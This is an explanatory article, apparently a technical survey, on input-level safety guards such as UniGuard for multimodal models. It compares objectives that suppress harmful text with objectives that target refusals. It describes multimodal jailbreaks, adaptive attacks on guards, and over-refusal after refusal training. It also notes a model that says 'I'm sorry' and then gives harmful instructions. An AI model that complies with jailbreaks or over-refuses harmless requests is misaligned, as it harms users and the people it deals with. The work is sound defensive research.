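# Training input-level guardrails for multimodal models by making harmful responses less likely

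## What an input-level guard is

An input-level guard is a safety component that blocks or changes a prompt before a language model answers it. Some guards protect multimodal models, which take images as well as text and answer in text.

An input-level guard alters what a user sends to a multimodal model before the model answers, leaving the model's weights unchanged. If the user sends a photograph and a message, the guard adds a fixed pattern of noise to the photograph, shifting pixel values by a limited amount, and attaches a fixed string of text to the message. The noise and the string are the same for every user and every request. *UNIGUARD* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard of this sort. One of its test prompts is an unfinished sentence about replying to "racist nobodies" on Instagram. Without the guard, the model continued in the first person, admitting to racism and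 claiming that everyone shares it. With the guard, the same model wrote that everyone has biases and that what matters is growing beyond them.

### Tokens and likelihood

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). For images, a component called a vision encoder turns small patches of the picture into vectors, which go into the prompt alongside the text vectors. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the software for the Llama 4 models cuts an image into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels, adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture, and represents all of this as a run of patch tokens, so a larger image takes up more of the prompt. The model then processes image and text together, so changing some pixels can change an answer, much as rewording a question can.

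The model writes its answer one token at a time. Given everything so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. A useful by-product is that the model gives a probability to any sentence at all, including sentences it would practically never write. One feeds in the prompt $x$, then the sentence $c$, reads off the probability the model gave to each successive token, and multiplies:

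$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(c_t \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

This product is the likelihood of $c$ after $x$. It shrinks quickly as $c$ gets longer, so people usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For a sentence of ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, the likelihood is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, and the log-likelihood is $10 \times \ln 0.5 \approx -6.9$.

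If a guard changes $x$ so that each of those ten probabilities falls to 0.25, the log-likelihood drops to about −13.9, which is a probability of roughly one in a million. Leaving nine tokens at 0.5 and lowering one to 0.001 gives almost the same log-likelihood, −13.1. So a low likelihood for a harmful sentence may mean that the model has become less likely to express the idea at all, or only that one word in the sentence has become very improbable.

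The model's weights and its input determine these probabilities. A frozen model's weights don't change while the guard is being trained or used, so the guard can only affect the probabilities by changing the input.

### Jailbreaks, and what images add

Developers train their models to avoid harmful output, and a jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce it anyway. In *Immune*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe a multimodal jailbreak as a carefully crafted pair of image and prompt, and argue that safety training alone may not be enough to stop such pairs.

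Images give an attacker more room than text does. Text is discrete, so each position in a prompt holds one token from the vocabulary, and a token can't be moved by one per cent. A single colour tile of 336 by 336 pixels holds 338,688 separate values, and each can shift slightly without making the picture look different. Because pixel values are close to continuous, an optimiser can calculate which way to move all of them at once. Defenders can use the same property, which is why one half of the guard that Oh and colleagues built consists of image noise.

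Harmful meaning can also come from the combination of text and image. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, give the example of the text "I want to fly" sent with a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. Each would pass a check on its own, but together they suggest suicidal intent. Zhang, Li and Lu (2026), in *CrossGuard*, call such attacks implicit and say that they are hard to detect and that researchers have little good data on them. Safeguards developed on ordinary text probably do not carry over fully to other kinds of input, either. *MULTIGUARD*, a workshop paper, lists images, audio and languages with little training data among the inputs that often get past standard safety mechanisms.

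### Judging, cleaning and adding

Guard classifiers label prompts as safe or unsafe so that the surrounding software can block the unsafe ones. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, released in April 2025, is a typical example. It is a separate model with 12 billion parameters that reads text and images together and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it lists the relevant categories from a set of fourteen, which range from violent crimes to false information about voting procedures. A prompt labeled "safe" goes to the main model unchanged.

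A developer can run a classifier such as Llama Guard 4 on prompts, answers, or both, but it acts as an input-level guard only when it checks prompts. When run on answers in Meta's in-house test with single images, Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 9% of the safe ones. In some of its internal tests, Meta found that checking prompts reduced safety violations more than checking answers did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Checking answers gives the main model a chance to respond safely to an unsafe prompt.

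Cleaning methods try to destroy whatever an attacker may have hidden in the prompt, without judging the prompt itself. Oh and colleagues compared their guard with several of these. One blurs the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, and another compresses it to a lower quality. A third, DiffPure, adds a little noise and then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to reconstruct a clean picture. All of them rely on the attacker's pattern being more fragile than the ordinary content of the image. If there is no fragile pattern, they have nothing to remove. For example, a genuine photograph of a person on a rooftop keeps its meaning after a mild blur.

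UniGuard, the method of Oh and colleagues, adds the same learned noise and text to each input. Training optimises both to make a collection of harmful sentences as improbable as possible. Adding them at run time takes far less computation than running a second large model. The approaches can also be combined. *GuardAlign*, a paper on a later defence, describes systems that first detect unsafe images and then put a safety prefix before the prompt.

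UniGuard adds the same noise to a holiday snapshot as to an attack. It does not classify prompts as safe or harmful, and it does not edit the model's answers. Some of the paper's wording suggests otherwise. It describes purifying malicious prompts, and it credits the guard in the Instagram example with identifying the inflammatory terms and rephrasing them. In that example, the model produced the milder sentence about biases by generating a new continuation from a different input.

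Unlike a classifier, UniGuard produces no record of blocked prompts and has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. If it interferes with harmless requests, the model's answers will be somewhat worse, and evaluators have to check for this deliberately.

### Where the definition stops

A system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, counts as an input-level guard if it includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. It changes the input before the model answers, its purpose is safety, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt is fixed and added to every input, but a person writes it rather than training it.

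UniGuard can be fully learned or partly handwritten. Oh and colleagues offer two versions of its text guard. One is found token by token by an optimiser, and the other is the sentence "DO NOT include harmful content in your response", which they kept because it is simple and people can read it. If a developer chooses the handwritten sentence, only the image half of the guard is learned.

Fine-tuning falls outside the definition because it changes the model's weights and leaves the user's prompt unchanged. VLGuard, one of the methods that Oh and colleagues compare with theirs, is therefore not an input-level guard, despite its name. It makes image-and-text models safer by training them further on safety data.

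Fine-tuning a model requires access to its weights, but an input-level guard can sit in front of a model that only its vendor can modify. Oh and colleagues trained their guard on an open model, LLaVA 1.5, then tried it on proprietary ones, including Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Zhu and colleagues add that safety training takes extra development time and computing power, can weaken a model's reasoning, and forces expensive retraining whenever a new problem appears. They were arguing for their own guard classifier, but the cost of retraining is an equally good reason to consider a guard that adds noise and text.

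### Who made UniGuard, and where it appeared

Sejoon Oh of Netflix wrote *UniGuard* with Yiqiao Jin and five others at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and they posted it as a preprint in November 2024. The following month, Oh announced that the Deployable AI workshop at AAAI 2025, a large general AI conference, had accepted it. Oh's *Publications (Google Scholar Profile)* lists that workshop as the only venue, and dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a preprint. The website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, also has an abstract of *UniGuard*, most likely from a workshop there. The paper seems to have appeared only at workshops, where review is usually lighter than for a conference's main programme, although Oh's CV of May 2026 shortens the venue to "AAAI 2025", which reads like the main conference (Oh, 2026). The models in its tests date from 2023 and 2024, several generations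 behind those in use in late 2026.

### Prompt tuning, the idea behind it

The finding that a learned addition to the input can steer a frozen model is older than UniGuard. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, started from the observation that a written prompt works by conditioning. Put some tokens $P$ in front of the input $X$, and the probability of an answer $Y$ becomes

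$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. With an ordinary prompt, every vector in $P$ has to be the vector of some real token, so improving the prompt means trying out different words. Lester and colleagues dropped that requirement. They let the vectors in $P$ take any values, kept $\theta$ fixed, and used gradient descent (repeated small steps in the direction that reduces the error) to adjust $P$ alone until the correct answers in a training set became as likely as possible.

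The learned part is very small. For the largest model tested, a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five such vectors contains 20,480 numbers. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompts learned this way matched full retraining of that model. They also outperformed hand-written prompts. GPT-3, with worked examples in its prompt, scored 71.8, and a prompt-tuned T5 with under a billion parameters scored higher. A fully retrained T5 with about a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters scored 89.3.

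Smaller models, though, lagged behind their fully retrained versions. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of such methods, estimates that prompt tuning catches up at around 10 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues used the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of LLaVA 1.5, which are close to that size, but a result on comprehension tasks is weak evidence about suppressing harmful text.

Oh and colleagues name Lester and colleagues' work as an inspiration, but they describe it a little loosely, as part of research showing that a few examples placed in the prompt can rival full fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues instead showed that training on whole labelled datasets can compress what the examples teach into a few vectors, and that those vectors outperform a handful of examples in the prompt. This result is still the relevant one for UniGuard, which also runs an optimiser over the input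 and leaves the model unchanged.

UniGuard learns pixel changes and, in its optimised version, tokens, which a developer can send to any model that takes images and text. Prompt tuning instead learns vectors that need not match any real token, so they can't be sent through a public interface that accepts only images and text. The training aims also differ. Lester and colleagues raised the likelihood of the correct answer to each example, while Oh and colleagues lower the likelihood of unwanted sentences, which leaves open what the model will write instead.

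## Suppressing harmful text compared with teaching a refusal

Oh and colleagues train UniGuard only to minimise the sum of $\log p(c \mid x)$ over the harmful sentences $c$ in its toxic corpus. This objective has no term for good answers or for harmless requests. Several groups have instead trained the same kind of guardrail to make a refusal, or some other safe answer, more likely. Both approaches are meant to reduce harm, but they can make quite different responses more likely.

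### What suppression has to assume

Oh and colleagues don't spell out why lowering the likelihood of a few hundred sentences should make a model safer in general. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. The harmful answers that a model might give resemble the sentences in the corpus.
2. An input that makes the corpus less likely also makes text resembling it less likely.
3. The probability that harmful text loses goes to harmless text.
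4. An addition trained on one attack image, as UniGuard's noise is, has the same effect with other images, prompts and models.

The contents of the corpus help in judging the first two premises, and tests on new inputs help in judging the last. The training objective mostly determines which text gains the probability taken from harmful responses. A refusal target would remove the need for a premise about this, because it specifies which text should become more likely.

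### A model with three possible answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt: a harmful sentence with probability 0.60, an equally harmful paraphrase with 0.25, and a refusal with 0.15. It answers harmfully 85% of the time. A guard then lowers the probability of the first sentence to 0.05 without targeting the other two answers. Their probabilities now total 0.95, and if they keep their old ratio, the paraphrase rises to about 0.59 and the refusal to about 0.36. The first sentence is now one-twelfth as likely, but the model still answers harmfully 64% of the time.

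If the guard instead raises the probability of the refusal to 0.95, only 0.05 is left for the two harmful texts combined, even if the developer didn't know that the paraphrase existed.

Assuming that the paraphrase and the refusal keep their old ratio overstates how much the refusal gains. A language model computes a score $z_i$ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A gradient step that lowers $\log p$ for the first harmful sentence also raises every other score in proportion to that option's probability. At the start, these probabilities are 0.25 for the paraphrase and 0.15 for the refusal, so the paraphrase's score rises more, and its advantage grows with every step. Repeating small steps on the three scores until the first sentence's probability reaches 0.05 leaves the paraphrase at about 0.76 and the refusal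 at about 0.19. The total probability of a harmful response falls only from 0.85 to 0.81.

The toy case is too pessimistic in one respect. It assumes an optimiser can move each of the three scores separately, but a guard changes the input, which moves all three at once. A sentence and its paraphrase share most of their meaning, so noise that lowers the score of one will probably lower the score of the other. If both fall to 0.05, the refusal gets 0.90 and the method works well.

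UniGuard depends on this spillover. Its corpus holds 574 harmful strings, and the model was already very unlikely to write any one of them word for word, so ruling out only those strings would barely change its output. Any protection the guard gives must come from making other harmful text less likely too. That doesn't settle what the model writes instead, which could be a refusal, a milder version of the same text, or nonsense.

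The published examples mostly show the guard making responses milder. One prompt from Oh and colleagues is an unfinished sentence about sociopaths and Valentine's Day. Without the guard, the model generates a long passage about how miserable and lonely the reader will be. With it, the model generates text saying that the day could feel tough and leave the reader feeling down. Both continuations open with the same insult, "narcissist". Softer wording is reasonable for a prompt like this, and arguably better than a refusal, but it would be no improvement if the prompt asked for dangerous instructions.

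There are also signs that the guards produce nonsense, but the evidence is mixed. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so broken text tends to score high. Under the stronger of two image attacks, Oh and colleagues measured a perplexity of 21.8 for undefended answers. The learned noise, or image guard, raised it to 93.2 when used alone with a noise bound of 32/255, which means that it could change each pixel value by at most an eighth of the full range. A 16-token optimised text guard alone raised it to 87.6. But the image guard with a noise bound of 64/255 lowered it to 5.0, and the complete guard with optimised text lowered it to 6.2. Under the weaker attack, the same complete guard scored 28.3, worse than the undefended model's 4.6. These figures vary too much to show a trend, and a few very strange answers can dominate an average perplexity. Oh and colleagues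 suggest that the ungrammatical tokens in the optimised text can cause "harmless but unexpected responses". Since gibberish usually passes a toxicity check, a low toxicity score can't establish that the probability taken from harmful text went to useful text.

### How hard each loss pulls

Training minimises a quantity called the loss, whose gradient determines how strongly each step moves a given score. For the loss $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of an unwanted text, the gradient with respect to that text's score is $1 - p$. Training therefore keeps pushing the score down, and pushes harder as the text becomes less likely. The gradient is 0.40 when $p$ is 0.60, 0.95 when $p$ is 0.05, and almost exactly 1 when $p$ is one in a million.

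Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, used a loss that behaves the other way. They wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves: when their standard model always picked the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their unlikelihood loss for an unwanted token is

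$$-\log(1 - p)$$

and its pull on the token's score is simply $p$. That is 0.60 at the start of the toy case and 0.05 at the end. Once a token is rare, the loss more or less leaves it alone, and the loss can't go below zero.

Training towards a refusal means minimising $-\log p$, where $p$ is now the refusal's probability. Each step raises the refusal's score with strength $1 - p$, which fades as the refusal becomes near certain. It also lowers every other answer's score in proportion to that answer's probability. In the toy case, the first step lowers the harmful sentence's score with strength 0.60 and the paraphrase's with strength 0.25, although neither appears in the loss.

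| Loss | Pull on the chosen text's score | At the start of the toy case | At the end | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p$ of the harmful sentence | $1-p$, downwards | 0.40 | 0.95 | none |
| $-\log(1-p)$ of the harmful sentence | $p$, downwards | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 |
| $-\log p$ of the refusal | $1-p$, upwards | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0 |

Replacing UniGuard's loss with unlikelihood would not by itself fix the toy case. For a single unwanted option with probability $p$, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only by a factor of $p/(1-p)$. Both losses therefore move the probabilities of the three answers along the same path, though unlikelihood slows down as $p$ falls. Stopping when the unwanted answer reaches 0.05 would leave the paraphrase at the same 0.76.

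Welleck and colleagues never relied on the penalty alone. Their token-level loss adds an ordinary likelihood term for the correct next token:

$$-\alpha \log(1 - p_{\text{unwanted}}) - \log p_{\text{correct}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term gives the freed probability a destination. The penalty still spreads some of it around: with $\alpha = 1$, their gradient analysis shows that every other token's score goes up whenever the unwanted token has a probability above 0.5.

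### A loss without a floor

The logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero, so an optimiser minimising $\log p$ can always lower it further. Nearly all of the decrease for a whole sentence can come from making one token very improbable.

The gradient makes this worse because its size at each token is $1 - p$, which is largest for improbable words and shrinks as the model becomes more confident. The last few words of a harmful sentence are often close to certain given the rest, so the loss has little effect on them. An optimiser may therefore reduce the loss mostly by making an opening word very unlikely, and the model could then start differently and arrive at the same content. It is unclear how far this happened in UniGuard, because Oh and colleagues report how toxic the answers were but not how much the likelihood of each token in the corpus fell.

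Scores can change only so far because the model's weights are frozen, the noise bound restricts every pixel, and the text guard can only use tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In practice, the loss therefore has a lower limit, even though the formula has none. Training still favours degenerate solutions, but it is unlikely to diverge completely.

### Lessons from unlearning

Researchers have seen such a runaway when training weights with the same loss for unlearning, which means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. A common unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by increasing the prediction error on the unwanted text. This minimises $\log p$ on that text, which is also UniGuard's objective.

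Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark with question-and-answer biographies of 200 fictional authors. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned all the biographies and tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Forgetting improved briefly, then general ability dropped towards zero and the model produced gibberish. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the best result came at the sixth gradient step, and results got drastically worse afterwards. The best time to stop varied from case to case without a pattern they could find, which makes early stopping hard to use as a fix.

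They attribute the problem to gradient ascent continuing to move the weights by roughly the same amount at each step, even on examples the model has already forgotten. For a simple logistic regression, they prove that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under their own loss the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number.

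Their loss, Negative Preference Optimization or NPO, multiplies the gradient for each unwanted text by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the original model assigned to the text, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. At the start of training, $p$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$, so the weight is 1. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies NPO to models that take images, with $\beta = 0.9$. At that setting, a text whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value has a weight of about 0.03. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. For any finite $\beta$ above zero, the loss also has a lower bound, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the steadier training to this bound.

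Another remedy is a retain term, which raises the likelihood of text that the model should still produce. Gradient ascent peaked and then collapsed with or without this term. With NPO, the term helped more than Zhang and colleagues expected. Increasing its weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability, perhaps because the term preserved normal sentence structure while NPO removed particular facts. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again. UniGuard's objective has neither a fading weight nor a retain term.

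These results don't transfer directly to a guard. Gradient ascent on weights can damage everything a model does, while bounded noise on an image can affect much less of its behaviour. Unlearning also has a looser standard for success. After NPO with a retain term, the model answered questions about forgotten authors with similar sentence templates and wrong details. That is the desired result when the aim is to forget a biography, but a guard fails if it only replaces one slur in a racist sentence with another. The premise about freed probability is therefore harder to satisfy for a safety guard than for unlearning.

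Zhang and colleagues also tried the equivalent of refusal training, using "I don't know" as the target for every question about an author the model was meant to forget, plus a retain term. The model then claimed ignorance on common-sense questions too. They concede that this may be tolerable if the only aim is to prevent undesirable output. A guard added to every input carries the same risk, because a string that makes refusals more likely after an attack may also make them more likely after a request to describe a holiday photo. Most designers of such guards have therefore added harmless requests to the training.

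### Text guards with a refusal as the target

Two text guards from early 2024 kept the model frozen and searched for tokens that make a refusal likely. Both used models that are now outdated, but their objectives are still informative.

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, trained a 20-token suffix on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They minimised $-\log p(y' \mid \tilde{x})$, where $y'$ is a refusal and $\tilde{x}$ is a harmful request after the worst available jailbreak, with the current suffix in place. For each of 25 harmful instructions, the training first picks whichever of three known jailbreaks makes the harmful answer most likely. It then tries replacement tokens in the suffix and keeps the one that makes the refusals most likely. It repeats the replacements for 500 steps and chooses the jailbreaks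 again every 50.

On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, the hardest attack for most models to resist used a second language model to rewrite requests until they worked. The suffix cut that attack's success rate from 82% to 16% on Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and from 50% to 6% on GPT-4, which Zhou and colleagues had not used for training. The suffix was less effective against handwritten jailbreaks on Vicuna, where it cut their success rate only from 79% to 70%, while rephrasing the user's prompt cut it to 15%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Vicuna had too little safety training for the suffix to build on.

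The gains were smaller when test conditions differed more from the training conditions. Zhou and colleagues tested the suffix against six attacks from HarmBench, which covers 400 behaviours. Four of the attacks had not been used in training. Average attack success on HarmBench fell from 48.0% to 29.6% for Vicuna and from 19.2% to 15.7% for GPT-4.

Their objective contains no harmless requests, yet they saw no unnecessary refusals. They think the models already tended to refuse the harmful instructions and that the suffix only strengthened this tendency. The suffix still lowered Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 6.57 to 5.96, and with short requests a model sometimes mentioned the strange suffix in its answer.

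Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, did put harmless requests into the objective. Their guard is a prefix of 15 tokens, and they minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\text{benign answer}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{refusal})$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is a negative log-likelihood. The refusals follow 25 harmful prompts, each with an attack string that the training updates in alternation with the guard. The benign answers belong to 100 ordinary questions that people had typed into the Bing search engine. Average success over five attacks fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama 2 of the same size. MT-Bench scores rose slightly on both. On GPT-4, however, the score fell from 9.32 to 8.77, so the benign term did not protect every model equally.

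In the tests by Mo and colleagues, lowering the weight $\alpha$ increased resistance to attacks but worsened general performance. UniGuard's loss has no weight for adjusting this trade-off. Its developers can change the noise bound or the length of the text, but this affects harmless and harmful requests alike.

An attacker who knows the prefix succeeds much more often. When Mo and colleagues let attackers optimise against the guarded Vicuna, success rates across four attacks ranged from 18% to 37%. These are far above the 1.8% average, but still well below the 55% to 92% for the unguarded model.

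How well a refusal target works probably also depends on how readily the frozen model already refuses. A handwritten safety reminder, one of the defences that Mo and colleagues compared with theirs, left average attack success unchanged at 70.8% on Vicuna but cut it from 32.6% to 1.4% on Llama 2. In terms of the toy case, raising the probability of a refusal is easier when it starts at 0.15 than when it starts at one in ten thousand. This is some reason to prefer suppression for weakly trained models, because making harmful text less likely doesn't require a ready refusal, though it does require some harmless answer that the model would give instead.

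### Image guards with safe targets

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, applied the refusal objective to images. They note that image-and-text models often refuse a harmful request in words but answer when the harmful part is in the picture. They train two forms of guard separately. One is bounded noise added to the image after resizing, much like UniGuard's, and the other is a set of free vectors inserted between the image and the text, as in prompt tuning.

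The loss has one part for harmful queries and one for harmless ones. On harmful queries, training raises the likelihood of a refusal. On harmless ones, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the outputs of the guarded and unguarded models. This is stricter than requiring a plausible answer, because the guarded model should give nearly the same probabilities as before.

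Their 1,000 training queries are worth a closer look, since they were designed to stop the guard from learning the wrong cue:

- 400 pair a harmful image with innocuous wording. There are 100 each for gore, insulting gestures, guns and pornography, and the target is a refusal drawn at random from a pool of different phrasings.
- 400 pair a harmless image with wording that closely copies the first group, and the target is the model's original answer.
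- 200 are general harmless queries, again with the original answer as the target.

Without the second group, a guard could learn to trigger refusals after a certain style of question and ignore the picture. The varied refusals serve a similar purpose, because no single token sequence minimizes the loss. Li and colleagues report that both forms increased refusals, including for kinds of harmful image outside the four training categories, and barely changed performance on harmless tasks. They also found that some of the models' layers responded strongly to harmful text but little to harmful images, and that the guard made these layers respond to images as well. This fits the idea that a refusal-trained guard mostly activates a behavior the model already has.

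Making a refusal more likely can be as superficial as making a harmful sentence less likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DAVSP*, show a model that begins with "I'm sorry" and then gives the harmful instructions. They criticize both kinds of objective, increasing the likelihood of safe answers and reducing that of harmful ones, on these grounds, and name UniGuard among the methods that have this problem.

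Their alternative trains on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They collect 470 malicious queries that the model readily refuses and 470 harmless ones, then average each group's activations at the last input token. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space that they call the harmfulness vector. Training moves the activations of malicious queries past one threshold along this direction and keeps those of harmless queries below another. An early version without thresholds pushed the groups as far apart as possible and badly damaged the model's usefulness. A smaller second term in the training loss still raises the likelihood of a target answer.

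DAVSP's guard is a border of trained pixels around a slightly shrunken copy of the user's image. Because the border sits outside the image, it adds no noise to the image, and its pixels can take much larger values than noise that has to stay invisible.

### Why the comparisons don't isolate the objective

*DAVSP* compares its defence with UniGuard on harmless tasks. On MM-Vet, a test of image understanding, LLaVA 1.5 with 13 billion parameters scored 39.2 without a defence, 39.1 with DAVSP and 29.9 with UniGuard. ESIII, another guard made of image noise, scored 37.6. Based on *DAVSP*'s descriptions of the two earlier guards, ESIII seems designed to produce safe answers, which would make it the closest counterpart to UniGuard with the opposite objective.

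UniGuard's largest loss was on questions that test language generation, where its score fell from 38.5 to 22.0, while ESIII's fell to 31.9. This would be expected if suppressing harmful text disturbed the model's writing as well as its processing of the image. The evidence is weak, though, because the two guards may differ in noise size, training data and accompanying text, and a team with its own competing method ran the tests. On MME, a separate benchmark, the gap between the guards was small. UniGuard scored 1,356 in total and ESIII 1,403, compared with 1,818 for the undefended model.

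Zhang, Lin and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison in their unlearning experiments. They tested gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training on the same model with the same data, and NPO gave the best balance. But all three methods changed the model's weights, and each was scored by how closely the result resembled a model never trained on the data. That measure penalises refusals that a safety developer might welcome.

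Oh and colleagues don't report a version of their guard trained to produce a refusal, so their results can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the noise. A direct test would change only the loss and keep the model, noise bound, attack image and number of steps fixed. It should probably compare at least four losses: UniGuard's, a fading loss such as unlikelihood or NPO, a loss with a refusal as its target, and that same refusal loss with an added term for harmless answers.

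Teaching a model what to say in place of harmful text would also require deciding what counts as a good answer, and a refusal is not always one. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, describe a user who asks where the lift is and attaches a picture of flames and smoke. Directions to the lift would be dangerous, and a refusal would not help the person get out. The right answer is a warning and directions for leaving safely.

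JudiAct, the guard trained by He and colleagues, is a separate 4-billion-parameter model that chooses between allowing a request, answering with a warning, asking for more information and refusing. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of attacks that use images, it cut attack success from 40.8% to 25.3%. It was trained on 20,126 labelled cases, compared with 1,000 queries for Security Tensors, and it has to examine each request. A fixed addition to the input can only shift the frozen model's own tendencies, so a single refusal target is a poor fit for a case like the burning building. UniGuard's loss does not favour a warning, a refusal or an irrelevant reply over the others.

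## What the toxic corpus contributes

UniGuard's training loss defines harm by a list of sentences. Oh and colleagues took the sentences from AdvBench, a benchmark that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced for testing attacks on language models. The case for the method rests on the assumptions that these sentences resemble the harmful answers a model might give, and that an input that makes them less likely also makes similar text less likely.

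### The strings in AdvBench

Zou and colleagues wrote 100 harmful strings by hand. They repeatedly drew five at random, showed them to a version of the Vicuna model without safety restrictions, and asked it for ten more. The strings cover profanity, graphic depictions, threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal suggestions. They run from 3 to 44 tokens, with a mean of 16. Zou and colleagues report 500 strings, but Oh and colleagues used 574, probably because the released file contains more than the round figure in the paper. At an average of 16 tokens each, the 574 strings total about 9,200 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words.

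Eleven of the fifteen example strings that Zou and colleagues print are threats or calls to do something harmful. One introduces instructions for making a weapon but ends before giving any. None contains technical information that would help anyone cause harm, and a 16-token string has little room for it.

AdvBench also has a set of harmful requests, which test whether a model will help with a task, but Oh and colleagues used only the strings. For the image guard, they placed each string directly after the system prompt and the attack image, with no user request in between. The training therefore covers a model that produces a threat without being asked, but not one that answers a harmful question. Harmful answers often open by agreeing to help, and a developer could add such openings to the corpus. But helpful answers to harmless questions open the same way, and UniGuard's loss has no term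 to keep the guard from making them less likely too.

AdvBench is also repetitive. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that over 45% of its 520 requests were nearly identical to at least one other request, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. They measured the requests, not the strings, but Zou and colleagues generated both with the same model and procedure, so the strings are probably repetitive too. Every string has equal weight in UniGuard's loss, so ten near-copies of one threat have ten times the weight of a single string on another subject.

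### Why a small corpus might be enough

Oh and colleagues say the corpus can be small because its sentences serve as few-shot examples, which help the model recognise jailbreaks and make the noise work across different attacks. This is at best an analogy, because few-shot examples are in the prompt when the model answers, while UniGuard uses its strings only during training, as text for the optimiser to make less likely. The deployed guard consists of noise and a suffix. The strings are also examples of harmful output, not of attacks, and the image guard is trained with just one attack image, so the optimiser can't learn from the strings how attacks vary.

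The analogy depends on the claim that suppressing 574 harmful sentences suppresses harmful text as a class. Oh and colleagues cite a reverse finding by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, that inputs tuned towards a few harmful sentences made models harmful well beyond those sentences. This is some evidence that harmful sentences are linked inside a model, but lowering a likelihood differs from raising one. A single improbable token is enough to make a threat unlikely, whereas nearly every token has to become likely for the threat to become likely, and a model in that state would probably write other threats as well.

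How far the suppression spreads probably depends on how the frozen model represents toxicity. Suppose there is a direction in its activations that tracks toxicity and little else. A small change to the input could then lower the probability of toxic text in general. If the same direction also carries unrelated concepts, the change will disturb unrelated text too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, call this overlap entanglement. For a feature $i$ with unit direction $v_i$, they define it as

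$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement of 0 means that a feature's direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means that another feature lies along the same line. In toy models with more features than dimensions, Li and colleagues found that features rare in the training data were highly entangled. Adding examples of these features sharply reduced their entanglement.

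They then trained language models with about a billion parameters from scratch. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, for the 25% model than for the clean one. The added posts had a much larger effect on how well the models could be controlled. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of texts about 13 demographic groups. Steering means shifting the model's activations along a toxicity direction while it generates text.

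| Intervention | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on toxic text made the model worse without treatment but better with it. The most relevant row is the written instruction, which asks for respectful and unbiased output, because it is a simple input-level guard. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that Oh and colleagues also used, the instruction barely changed the clean model's score, from 31.2 to 31.0, but cut the 10% model's score from 46.1 to 24.8.

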